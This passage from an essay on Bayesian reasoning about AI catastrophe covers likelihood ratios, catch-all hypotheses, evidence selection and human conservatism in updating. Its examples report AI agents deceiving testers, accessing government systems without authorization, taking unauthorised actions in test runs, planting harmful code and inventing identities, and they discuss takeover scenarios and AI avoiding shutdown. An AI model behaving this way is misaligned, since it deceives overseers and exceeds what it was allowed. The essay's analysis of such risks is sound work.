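Some statisticians reject averaging. Royall and his fellow likelihoodist Jeffrey Blume hold that the law of likelihood does not apply to composite hypotheses, as Zhang (2009) reports in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*. One of Royall's examples is a trial in which a new treatment worked for 9 of 17 patients, while the standard treatment works for about 20%. This result is 89 times as probable if the new treatment works for 50% of patients as if it works for 20%. But it is 1/22 as probable if the new treatment works for 90% as if it works for 20%. "The new treatment is better" covers both 50% and 90%, so Royall suggests comparing particular success rates.

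Sober's favourite example, the eclipse observations, is a comparison Royall would allow. Einstein's theory and the Newtonian calculation each predicted a specific angle by which the Sun would bend starlight. The hypothesis "Einstein was wrong" predicts no particular angle, because the angle depends on which other theory is right. Sober therefore limits the law of likelihood to comparisons between specific theories.

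Zhang finds this too restrictive, since doctors need to know whether a treatment is better and not just how 50% compares with 20%. He proposes comparing the best-fitting member of each hypothesis. In Royall's trial, the best-fitting success rate above 20% is 9/17, which beats the best rate at or below 20% by a factor of 91. No prior is needed. (Averaging with equal weight on every rate within each hypothesis gives about 270, so the choice of rule matters even when both agree on the direction.)

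Zhang's argument starts from the intuitive principle that evidence supporting one hypothesis over a rival should also support anything that hypothesis implies over the same rival. Bayes factors violate this principle. For Y, the report supports takeover over a good outcome by 0.9 to 0.79, and takeover implies catastrophe, yet the report supports a good outcome over catastrophe.

Al-Labadi and colleagues think breaking the principle is fine, because evidence concerns changes in belief. They imagine picking a random person and learning that they support vaccination against COVID-19. This might make it more probable that the person is a university graduate over 20, but less probable that the person is over 20. That can happen if graduates are a small share of adults and other adults support vaccination less than teenagers do. Likewise, the report raises Y's probability of takeover, but takeover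 is a small part of what Y means by catastrophe, and the report counts against the rest.

Zhang's rule also works badly for AI. In the example it gives 0.9/0.9, or 1, for both readers, who agree only because the rule ignores their views on which scenarios are probable. Anyone could also strengthen a hypothesis by adding an outlandish scenario that fits the news, since only the best fit counts. The rigged coin from the first section is an extreme case. After any 20 flips, Zhang's rule would favor "the coin was rigged to produce some particular sequence" over a fair coin by the same million to one. Averaging over all possible sequences with equal weights gives a Bayes factor of exactly 1. This is clearly better, because someone who says the coin is rigged but has no idea how makes the same predictions as someone who says it is fair.

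### How vagueness changes the result

Averaging has a drawback of its own, which is that a hypothesis can lose because someone has spread its weights too widely. Suppose a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 flips. A coin with a 51% chance of heads would produce this result 7.4 times as often as a fair coin, and the p-value is a little under 5%, so a conventional test would reject the fair coin. The Bayes factor depends on what "unfair" means:

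| Range of possible biases, all equally likely | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 49% to 51% | 2.3 in favour of unfair |
| 45% to 55% | 1.1 in favour of fair |
| 0% to 100% | 11 in favour of fair |

This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Al-Labadi and colleagues describe how, for measurements with no upper or lower limit, a wide enough prior can produce arbitrarily strong evidence for the precise hypothesis, however badly the data fit it. More data don't necessarily help. With 501,000 heads in a million flips, the p-value is about the same as before, but the factor in favour of a fair coin rises from 11 to about 108.

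The same thing can happen to p(doom). Suppose X adds a fourth catastrophic scenario, in which AI companies stop publishing test results before the disaster, and gives the report a likelihood of only 0.05 in that scenario. If X moved 60% of the weight for catastrophe to this scenario, X's factor would drop from 2.1 to 0.92. The lower limit of 0.56 would no longer hold, because it came from a list in which no scenario made the report improbable. Someone who says AI could go wrong in a thousand equally likely ways may similarly find that most news counts against catastrophe, because few of those ways made the news likely.

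The effect is reasonable if the weights are what the person believes. Kass and Raftery show that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between two hypotheses' scores for predicting the data, and someone who spreads their predictions over many outcomes should get less credit when one of them occurs. The effect becomes misleading when people choose equal weights just because they don't know what else to choose.

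### Reporting a likelihood for each scenario

The simplest remedy is to publish the six likelihoods in the table instead of one factor. X, Y and any other reader can then apply their own weights. An author who also wants a summary can give the range of factors over reasonable weights. Blume recommends something similar for ordinary statistics, where he thinks a graph of the likelihood for every possible value needs no further summary.

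A reader then has to supply four more numbers, two for each side, since the three weights on a side must add up to 1. Many people who can give a p(doom) have never thought about how probable "alignment is hard but solved" is compared with "AI progress is slow". Zhang's complaint about Royall's pairwise comparisons also applies here. Even after many comparisons, it may be unclear whether the data support the hypothesis people asked about.

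It's also unclear how finely to divide the scenarios. "Takeover by misaligned AI" covers both a secret takeover by one company's model and an open revolt by many, and its likelihood of 0.9 is already an average over such cases. A sensible rule is to split a scenario only if the evidence is noticeably more likely under some of its parts than others. In the example, misuse and gradual loss of control both have a likelihood of 0.5, so combining them would change nobody's factor. They would need to be separate if the evidence were a report of terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. A list that suits one piece of evidence may therefore be too coarse for the next, and an author who wants to keep a single list throughout has to make it longer than any one observation requires.

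A more detailed scenario has a more definite likelihood, but each added detail makes the scenario less probable. If an author lists only detailed takeover scenarios, the table will omit most of the ways a takeover could happen.

The scenarios must also not overlap, or some futures will count twice in the weights. For example, a misaligned AI might help a terrorist as part of its own plan, which could fall under takeover or misuse. Either label works, as long as the author tells readers which one they chose.

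### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

Two people may appear to disagree about evidence because they have defined catastrophe differently. Suppose Y, with a p(doom) of 20%, now uses the word only for takeovers. Y's probability of catastrophe is then 4%, and the other 96% covers misuse and gradual loss of control as well as every good outcome. None of Y's beliefs about the world has changed, but the report's Bayes factor rises from 0.73 to 1.2:

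| What Y counts as a catastrophe | Before the report | After the report | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, misuse or gradual loss of control | 20% | 15.5% | 0.73 |
| Takeover only | 4% | 4.8% | 1.2 |

Y could truthfully tell one person that the report is evidence for an AI catastrophe and another that it is evidence against one. Someone who heard both statements might conclude that Y was confused or had changed sides.

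A deadline causes a similar problem. If the question is whether a catastrophe will happen by 2040, a takeover in 2045 counts as a good outcome. Suppose X has a p(doom) of 20%, expects half of each kind of catastrophe to come after the deadline, and thinks the report is equally likely whether the catastrophe comes early or late. X's Bayes factor is then 1.9 for a catastrophe by the deadline, compared with 2.1 for a catastrophe at any time. If X's p(doom) were 60%, the factor for a catastrophe by the deadline would be 1.4, because late catastrophes would make up more of the probability that no catastrophe happens by 2040. With a deadline, the overall p(doom) affects the Bayes factor even if the weights on the six scenarios stay the same.

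The remedy is to state the event and the date before giving any number. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament described in the previous section, for example, estimated the probability of extinction by 2100. Their estimates can be compared with one another, but not directly with a p(doom) that has no date and includes a permanent loss of control.

A fixed definition also has drawbacks. It leaves out outcomes that some readers care about, such as a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people but from which humanity recovers. It also draws arbitrary lines, so a near-extinction in 2101 would not count as a catastrophe. Publishing a likelihood for each scenario helps because readers can move a scenario from one side of the ratio to the other and recalculate. This doesn't work if a scenario contains both kinds of outcome, as "people misuse AI" does if some misuse leads to extinction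 and some does not.

### Scenarios nobody has thought of

The six scenarios surely don't cover everything, but the formula assumes that they do. The statistician George Barnard raised this objection in a 1962 discussion, which *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reproduces. Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and he doubted that we can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. A common response is to add a catch-all hypothesis that something not on the list is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, a doctor's list of diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms ends with "some unknown disease". When researchers discover a new disease, it joins the list, and the catch-all then covers only the diseases that remain unknown.

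Nobody knows how probable the evidence is under the catch-all. If AI goes wrong in a way that nobody has imagined, the probability of a report of a deceptive model may be anything from 0 to 1. If X gives 10% of the weight on each side to the catch-all and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the factor could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4. If X gives it 30%, the range is 1.0 to 3.2, and X can no longer be sure that the report favours catastrophe by any useful amount. These ranges are probably too wide, since there is no reason to think that an unimagined catastrophe would make the report impossible and an unimagined good outcome would make it certain. But someone who quotes the factor to two significant figures, as 2.1, is assuming that the catch-all doesn't matter.

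Comparing two listed scenarios avoids the problem, because the report is three times as probable under takeover as under "alignment is easy" whatever other scenarios are possible. This is an advantage of Royall's approach, but such a comparison can't show whether a catastrophe has become more probable, which is what most people want to know.

A catch-all hypothesis also limits the prior that people can give to scenarios they invent after seeing the evidence. If somebody reads about GPT-6.1 Astra and thinks of a new way for AI to go wrong that fits the news perfectly, its prior has to come out of the catch-all's, and the ratios between the older scenarios' priors should stay the same. The new scenario may have a likelihood near 1, but it is only one of many that the catch-all might have contained, so it should start with a small share of the catch-all's prior.

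In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to shrink the catch-all hypothesis. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that, in their phrase, God alone knows. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how probable each one is and how much damage it would do. The organisers publish each story with a revised estimate of the total risk, then repeat the process.

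Carpenter and colleagues base their approach on an exercise in which the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The program specified the amount of radioactive caesium in the car and the direction of the wind, although no such attack had ever happened. For AI, they sketch a scenario in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

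They separate the two jobs because a frightening story can make its author overestimate its probability, while underwriters who didn't write it can give it a very low one. The underwriters' probabilities could also serve as the weights in a Bayes factor. To get the likelihoods, it would be easy to also ask the underwriters how probable the latest news would be if each story were going to come true. This would also need stories of good outcomes, which the proposal leaves out. As the example of X and Y showed, omitting them could hide most of the disagreement.

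Carpenter and colleagues also use a mathematical model to compare this process with an analyst who doesn't write scenarios systematically. In the model, an analyst who happens to notice 30% of the imagined risk underestimates the expected losses from it by 70%. If the analyst would gradually notice more risks anyway, the process helps most in the early rounds. But the model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates. If the underwriters are wrong about AI, for which they have no claims history, the process could produce confident figures that are no better than the analyst's.

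Each round costs money, so Carpenter and colleagues recommend continuing only while the expected benefit of another story exceeds the cost of writing and assessing it. Writers may also keep producing stories that resemble familiar ones, or prefer dramatic disasters to dull ones. Diverse teams can reduce these blind spots, but some catastrophes will remain unimagined, and the model takes their number as given. Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who has written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is left. An analyst making this mistake in a table of scenarios would shrink the catch-all a little with each new entry and eventually drop it.

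A misaligned AI system that can plan might choose harmful actions that nobody has imagined, because people would be less prepared to detect them. The catch-all hypothesis would then deserve more weight than a count of missing scenarios suggests. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that some scenarios should stay private, which conflicts with publishing a likelihood for every scenario so that readers can apply their own weights. An author could publish likelihoods for broad categories and withhold the detailed scenarios, but readers would then have to trust the author's averages within each category.

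## Stating what was observed and where the counting starts

A likelihood needs an exact statement of the evidence as well as exact hypotheses, and "the news about GPT-6.1 Astra" is too vague. People learned different things about the model from different places, and they already knew different things when they did. Written in full, the likelihood ratio is:

$$\frac{P(E \mid H, K)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H, K)}$$

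Here $E$ is the observation and $K$ is the background knowledge, meaning everything a person had already taken into account. Authors usually leave out $K$ because it appears in every term, but a reader with a different $K$ may get a different ratio from the same $E$.

### One event, three pieces of evidence

In September 2026 researchers at OpenAI saw test results, the public saw a statement from OpenAI, and many people saw only a headline.

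The Wall Street Journal did not name the two safety evaluations on which Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. For the predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names about a dozen alignment evaluations, including one on deception in coding and one with a broken search tool. Suppose GPT-6.1 took twelve such tests, was no better or worse than GPT-6, and each score rose or fell by chance. The probability that at least two scores fell would be 99.7%. "Worse on two unnamed tests" is therefore almost worthless as evidence by itself, and most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's judgement that the results were bad enough to cancel a launch.

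Reports differ on whether OpenAI itself called its model deceptive. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work, and attributes the claim of greater deception to the Journal. But Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, attributes the word "deceptive" to OpenAI. A company is less likely to call its own model deceptive than to say that it fell short, so anyone giving a likelihood for the statement should quote its exact words.

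The headlines vary even more. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) keeps to the company's phrase, while *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the same decision much more harshly. The probability of a harsh headline depends partly on how journalists write headlines.

Some illustrative figures show how much the choice of evidence can matter. Suppose a bad test result has a 50% chance of occurring if we are heading for a catastrophe and 25% if we are not. Companies are more secretive if we are heading for one, and announce a bad result 30% of the time rather than 60%. If they keep a bad result quiet, the press finds out anyway 30% of the time. When there is no bad result, the press still runs an alarming story 5% of the time.

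| Evidence | Likelihood if catastrophe | Likelihood if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad test result, seen from inside the company | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| The company announces a bad result | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| The press runs an alarming story | 28% | 22% | 1.3 |

Each ratio is right for the person who made that observation. The announcement has a ratio of 1 because the bad result is a worrying sign and the company's openness is an equally strong reassuring one. If readers of the alarming story found out that the result had leaked against the company's wishes, their ratio would be 3.5. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* went out before OpenAI had answered Reuters, but it did mention that Jain had spoken to the Journal, so its readers could tell that this was closer to an announcement than a leak. (Ten outlets that repeat the Journal's story are also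 not ten separate observations.)

### What the prior already includes

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, anyone following the subject already knew of a series of incidents from that summer. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* describes one from 18 June, when an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending got into a Medicare statistics service and three other government systems. Someone who last stated a p(doom) in May should count these incidents as new evidence, but someone who updated on 27 September has already counted them and should ask only how surprising the shelving was given those incidents.

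The earlier incidents also change the likelihoods. A bad test result might have had a ratio of 2 in May, but if someone concluded from the summer's incidents that such results were common in both kinds of world, they might now put the likelihoods at 70% and 50%, for a ratio of 1.4. A report of "twice as likely" therefore needs a date and a short list of what the prior includes.

People can also interpret the same test score differently because their background knowledge differs. GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment scores were mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time and the problems to get harder, so he takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. A reader who expects the tests to stay equally informative would see no change.

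### Results that people searched for or filtered

How a result reached the reader is part of the evidence. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) study this problem in science, where generative AI has made convincing results easy to produce. They treat "this looks convincing" as the observation and ask how much it supports "this is genuine". A genuine result nearly always looks convincing, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio therefore depends mostly on the denominator, which is how often a result looks convincing when it isn't genuine.

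One of their examples is about reconstructing what a person is seeing from brain activity. If the test is whether the reconstructed image looks realistic, a genuine reconstruction might pass 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06. If the test is whether the image can be used to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, which gives a ratio of 90.

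The same is often true of AI risk. Someone who expects a takeover will probably say that alarming test results are almost certain along the way, perhaps 90% likely. Raising that to 100% would increase the ratio by only 11%, while lowering the likelihood of those results in a world that ends well from 90% to 9% would multiply the ratio by ten. It is therefore most useful to ask how often we would see such results if everything were going to turn out fine. Readers X and Y in the previous section also disagreed mostly about that likelihood. Kamitani and Shirakawa concede that their rule is only approximate and fails when the numerator is not close to 1. For an observation that is rare in either world, such as a model that runs undetected on stolen servers for months, both likelihoods matter equally.

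Selection raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio. In the paper's running example, a spurious result looks convincing once in 50 attempts and a genuine one 90% of the time, so a single planned attempt has a ratio of 45. If a researcher makes 20 attempts and publishes the best, a spurious result will look convincing 33% of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.7. (This keeps the 90% fixed. If genuine results also got 20 attempts, the ratio would be 3.0.) After about 35 attempts, a convincing result is more likely than not even if there is nothing to find. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that Bayes' rule isn't at fault here. A researcher who still reports 45 has described the observation as "this attempt looked convincing" when it was "one of 20 attempts looked convincing".

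A safety incident can mislead in the same way. UA.News relays a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that OpenAI and Anthropic agents took real, unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. Suppose we want to know whether such agents misbehave in 8% of runs or in 1%. Seeing at least one run go wrong is only 1.4 times as probable at 8% as at 1%, because with 122 runs something would probably go wrong either way. Seeing exactly 10 go wrong is about 290,000 times as probable. This figure is too high if the runs were not independent, but the count is clearly much better evidence of the rate than the worst incident is. Some of the test tasks made the goal difficult or impossible to reach, so the 8% may not apply to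 ordinary use.

According to Rai, OpenAI has been reviewing what its newer models did during testing and has said it may find more incidents. Further disclosures are therefore to be expected under either hypothesis, so the fact that OpenAI discloses another incident has a likelihood ratio close to 1, though the details of the incident may still be informative. A lack of disclosures can be equally uninformative. OpenAI took almost three months to report the Australian incident, so a quiet July mostly reflected the reporting delay and was little reason for reassurance.

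### Arguments and old evidence

Much of the case for AI risk rests on arguments rather than incidents. One argument, older than ChatGPT, is that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Someone can find it convincing without any new event. It's not clear how to represent that change of mind as a likelihood ratio.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a version of the problem in 1980, using the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury passes closest to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. Astronomers had known about this for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it, and physicists count it as strong support for the theory. But a person who is certain of a fact gives it a probability of 1 under every theory. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so it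 seems that nothing we already know can support any theory.

Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein did learn something in 1915, namely that his theory predicted the shift. Bayesian theory usually assumes that people know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Real people do not, and Garber showed that discovering one can raise a theory's probability. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) later gave conditions under which learning that a theory explains a known fact must raise it. Critics object that this explains Einstein's excitement but not why the shift still supports relativity for a student who learned the theory and its prediction together. Colin Howson suggested calculating the probabilities a person would have if they did not know the fact. Jan Sprenger similarly reads a likelihood as how probable the shift would be if we supposed the theory true, whatever we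 know about Mercury.

Garber's answer suits a person hearing an argument about AI for the first time. That person observes that a convincing argument for catastrophe exists, and the likelihood ratio of this observation depends on how often people produce convincing arguments for false conclusions. If people would produce such an argument 90% of the time when the danger is real and 50% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.8. Clever people have spent years looking for arguments about AI risk, so the 50% may be too low.

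"The arguments are bad" is a different statement from "I think this is unlikely," though people often offer the first as a reason for the second. If someone finds the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, weak, that is evidence against the danger only if a better book would probably have been written if the danger were real. Otherwise the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the reader should stay at their prior.

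Howson's answer is harder to apply to people who have known the arguments for years. They would have to work out what they would believe without them, and hardly anyone wrote down a probability when they first heard them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, recalls first hearing of it at a picnic in 2013, laughing, and asking whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. That reaction would be difficult to turn into a prior. Somebody now at 10% could say that they started at 0.1% and the arguments had a likelihood ratio of 111, or that they started at 5% and the arguments had a ratio of 2.1. Both fit their current belief, and no record exists to show which is right. Sprenger's reading works for Mercury because relativity gives a definite angle, but no theory of AI catastrophe gives a definite probability for the evidence we have.

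The most practical solution is to start counting on a particular date and include the arguments in the prior. An author might write, "On 1 September I was at 10%, having read the standard arguments on both sides, and the ratios below cover what has happened since." Readers can then check the ratios against dated events. However, the ratios leave out the arguments, which may account for most of the disagreement between the worried and sceptical camps.

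### Expected updates cancel out

Some rules about future evidence apply to everybody, whatever their prior. The most important is that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a person expects to have after the evidence arrives:

$$P(H) = P(E) \, P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E) \, P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

Yudkowsky has popularised the rule that the expected posterior must equal the prior, under the name "conservation of expected evidence". Suppose a person's p(doom) is 10%, and they think a bad test result is 50% likely if there will be a catastrophe and 25% likely if not. They should then expect a bad result with 27.5% probability. A bad result would raise their p(doom) to 18.2%, and a good one would lower it to 6.9%. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each result, is 10%.

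If a bad result is evidence for catastrophe, a good one must be evidence against it. Here the likelihood ratios are 2 for the bad result and 0.67 for the good one. Someone breaks the rule if they took the shelving of GPT-6.1 as proof of danger but would also have called a release reckless and raised their p(doom). An optimist breaks it too if they find the cancellation reassuring and would have found a launch reassuring.

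Carlsmith, writing after the release of GPT-4, applied this to people who became much more worried each time they tried a new model. If they could foresee that GPT-5 would frighten them, they should have been more worried already. Under this rule, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. For example, a person at 1% should be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 10%. If they had more than a 10% chance of reaching it, their average future probability would be above 1% even if it fell to zero in every other case.

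The probability of repeated swings is limited too. A rise from 20% to 30% has a probability of at most two thirds, and a fall back to 20% at most seven eighths. The chance of making this round trip ten times is therefore less than half a percent, so someone whose p(doom) goes up and down with every news cycle is probably reacting to mood.

But the rule concerns averages, so a person can still think they will probably become more worried. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be frighteningly clever. If their p(doom) would be 50% in that case and 10% otherwise, it should be 42% now. They have an 80% chance of moving up by only 0.5 bits and a 20% chance of moving down by 2.7 bits.

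Worry can also rise before it falls when the danger depends on some likely event happening first. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will build human-level AI by a certain date, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if that happens. Their p(doom) by then is 4%, and it will probably rise to 5% when the technology arrives, then fall if the world survives it. The rise can't be large, since an event that is 80% likely can raise the probability by a factor of at most 1.25. Carlsmith thinks that people who consider a catastrophe unlikely should generally expect to get calmer as evidence comes in. If they keep getting more worried, that suggests they were making a mistake earlier, though the remedy is to admit it rather than stick to the old number.

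### Can the evidence so far tell rival views apart?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that evidence will not settle the probability of AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific approach gives about the same figure. The chance of a huge asteroid strike is canonical, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and new observations bring their estimates together. For AI, the post compares two frameworks. One, based on a parable by Yudkowsky, treats advanced AI as an incoming asteroid. The other, based on a paper by Nick Bostrom, treats it as risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Each framework makes different futures simple to describe, so their priors differ.

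The post's central claim, "evidential screening", is that a year without a catastrophe fits the theory that AI will eventually kill everyone just as well as the theory that all will be well. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so each side keeps its prior. The author claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change this.

This is true of views on which the danger begins only when AI systems become capable enough to take over, because a pessimist would then expect the years before that point to be quiet. It isn't true if the risk is the same every year. Twenty quiet years are 2.7 times less probable if the annual risk is 5% than if it is 0.1%, and a thousand would almost rule out the 5% view. The post's mathematical appendix is also more cautious than its main text. Its theorem assumes that screening holds, and the post does not show that the history of AI meets this condition.

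A stronger objection is that this history includes much more than the absence of a catastrophe, such as how training works, how companies behave under pressure and what happened in the summer of 2026. Somebody who expected alignment to be easy would probably have given a low probability to hundreds of agents joining an attack on another company. The author could reply that optimistic and pessimistic theories can both account for every event so far. They can if people adjust them afterwards, but a theory adjusted to fit events deserves a smaller prior.

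The post's other claim about evidence, "differential screening", is harder to dismiss. Its example is a new model that finds many unknown security flaws. Someone using the asteroid framework sees capabilities outpacing control and raises their estimate of the risk, while someone using the surgery framework sees a warning that will make governments take the risk seriously and lowers theirs. The post models the gap between them as a random walk, with some observations widening it and others narrowing it. If the gap starts at 7.7 bits, like the one between the worried and sceptical camps, and each observation changes it by half a bit, it would take 77 observations on average to close if 40% of them widened it, and 770 if 49% did. If 60% widened it, the two would have only a 0.2% chance of ever agreeing.

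X and Y show how this can happen without any mistake. They agreed on the likelihood of a report that a model deceived its testers in each of six scenarios, and differed only in the weights. Suppose both start at 20% and see one such report after another, each independent of the others within any given scenario:

| Reports | X's p(doom) | Y's p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 34% | 15.5% |
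| 3 | 58% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 67% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 67% | 5.9% |

X and Y move apart and then stop. The reports rule out every scenario except the two that make the reports 90% likely, "takeover by misaligned AI" and "alignment is hard but solved". Further reports can't distinguish these two, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and X and Y keep their original relative weights on them. This is the screening described in the post, but here it comes from repeated observations of one kind. A random walk with a fixed share of gap-widening evidence does not describe it, because after about ten reports no further report widens the gap.

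X and Y would update again if they observed something more likely under one of the two remaining scenarios than under the other. For example, they could check whether further safety training makes the next model more honest. If the chance that it doesn't were 70% under takeover and 30% under "hard but solved", X and Y would now both give that failure a likelihood ratio of 2.3, since neither still gives significant weight to any other scenario. The post similarly recommends that rival camps agree before a test on what its result would mean.

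The post also objects to defining catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody could confirm such a loss by observation, because recovery might always come later, so any rule that gives a verdict after a finite time will misjudge some futures. The post argues that reducing these errors takes information that neither data nor computation can supply. This objection applies only to catastrophes defined by what happens forever after. Human extinction by 2100 avoids the problem, since an observer could in principle check it on a particular day.

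## Judging how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis

After fixing the hypotheses and writing down the evidence, a person still has to estimate how probable that evidence is under each hypothesis. In AI risk these estimates come from judgement, so reporting a likelihood ratio is only worthwhile if people judge ratios at least as well as they judge final probabilities. Psychologists began to study how well people make these judgements in the early 1960s, mostly in experiments with bags of poker chips.

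### What people do with poker chips

One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws twelve chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and a second holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws eight reds and four blues from it, with replacement. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 in favour of the mostly red bag and each blue chip has the inverse, so the four blues cancel four of the reds. The other four reds give a ratio of $(7/3)^4$, or about 30, and a posterior of 97%. Most people answer between 70% and 80%. Psychologists call this conservatism, because people revise their probabilities in the right direction but not far enough.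 Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that it takes two to five observations to change a person's mind as much as one observation should.

People update too little even when they are given the likelihoods. Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, showed students dots on a simulated radar screen and how probable each dot was under each of four hypotheses. The students only had to combine the numbers. When the correct answer was 95%, they typically said something between 50% and 75%, and when it was 1%, they might say 15%.

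The size of the error depends on how strong the evidence is. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people were less conservative when each chip told them less. In one group, twelve people gave their odds on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The third column of the table gives the weight of evidence in their answers (the logarithm of the ratio they acted on) as a share of the correct weight, so 1 would be perfect:

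| Share of the main colour in each bag | Correct ratio for one chip | Share of the correct weight | Ratio people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.42 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 0.32 | 1.7 |

The strongest chip is worth almost five times as much as the weakest, but the group treated every chip as worth between 1.3 and 1.7. They overreacted to the weakest evidence. This isn't universal, since six student journalists who later did a similar task averaged 0.89, 0.99 and 0.72 for the same three kinds of bag.

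### Why people are conservative

One explanation is misaggregation: people understand what each chip shows but combine the chips badly. If this is right, it strongly supports the proposal, because people could judge a ratio for each piece of evidence and leave the multiplication to a calculator. In one study from the 1960s, nurses judged likelihood ratios for patients' signs and symptoms after an operation, and also gave probabilities for the patients' condition. Multiplying the ratios gave much larger odds than the nurses' probabilities implied, but the study had no independent standard to show which was closer to the truth. Edwards thought misaggregation was probably the main cause of conservatism. In *Misaggregation Explains Conservative Inference About Normally Distributed Populations*, Wheeler and Edwards tested it against the two rival explanations and also favored misaggregation.

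The first rival explanation is misperception, in which people combine the chips correctly but underestimate how much evidence each chip provides. They will then report ratios that are too close to 1, and multiplying those ratios with a calculator will compound the error. Several experiments seemed to support misperception, because people's likelihoods were too cautious by about as much as their posteriors. Edwards replied that these experiments had asked for the likelihood of a whole sample of chips. People already had to combine several observations in their heads to give one, so the experiments couldn't separate the two explanations.

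The other rival explanation is that people avoid extreme numbers. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, found that people revised their odds almost perfectly between about 1 to 10 and 10 to 1, and too little beyond that. When Du Charme gave them different prior odds, the accurate range shifted to centre on the new prior. This would explain why, in several other experiments, people handled the first observation well and later ones badly. Someone who starts with a p(doom) of 1% could therefore be expected to revise sensibly up to about 9% and too little after that, while a ratio for a single ordinary piece of news would fall well within the accurate range.

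It's hard to tell which of these explanations applies to debates about AI risk, and more than one may be true. If people combine evidence badly or avoid extreme numbers, that is a reason to ask them for ratios one at a time. Misperception gives no such reason, and it seems the most worrying of the three for AI, because people in the laboratory could at least see what was in the bags.

### Neglected priors and weak signals

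In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported an error that looks like the opposite of conservatism. Participants read short descriptions of people who they were told had been picked at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. The odds that a given person was an engineer should have been 5.4 times as high in the first case as in the second. The average answers were 55% and 50%, which makes the odds only 1.2 times as high. Participants had mostly ignored the prior, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

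The two errors can occur together, because a person may give too little weight to the evidence and also too little to the prior. A common way to describe this is:

$$\text{stated odds} = (\text{likelihood ratio})^c \times (\text{prior odds})^d$$

In Bayes' rule, $c$ and $d$ both equal 1. Conservatism makes $c$ smaller than 1, and base-rate neglect makes $d$ smaller than 1. Suppose both are 0.5 for a person whose prior for an AI catastrophe is 1% and who sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The correct posterior is 3.9%, but this person will say 17%. Their answer is more than four times too high, even though they underreacted to the evidence, because base-rate neglect pulls the prior towards 50%.

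Base-rate neglect is a good reason to ask for likelihood ratios, since judging a ratio doesn't require a prior. The same bias makes published p(doom)s harder to interpret. Someone who ignored the prior completely would in effect be publishing a likelihood ratio, converted into a probability as though the prior had been 50%. Most people presumably give the prior some weight but too little, and a reader can't tell how much.

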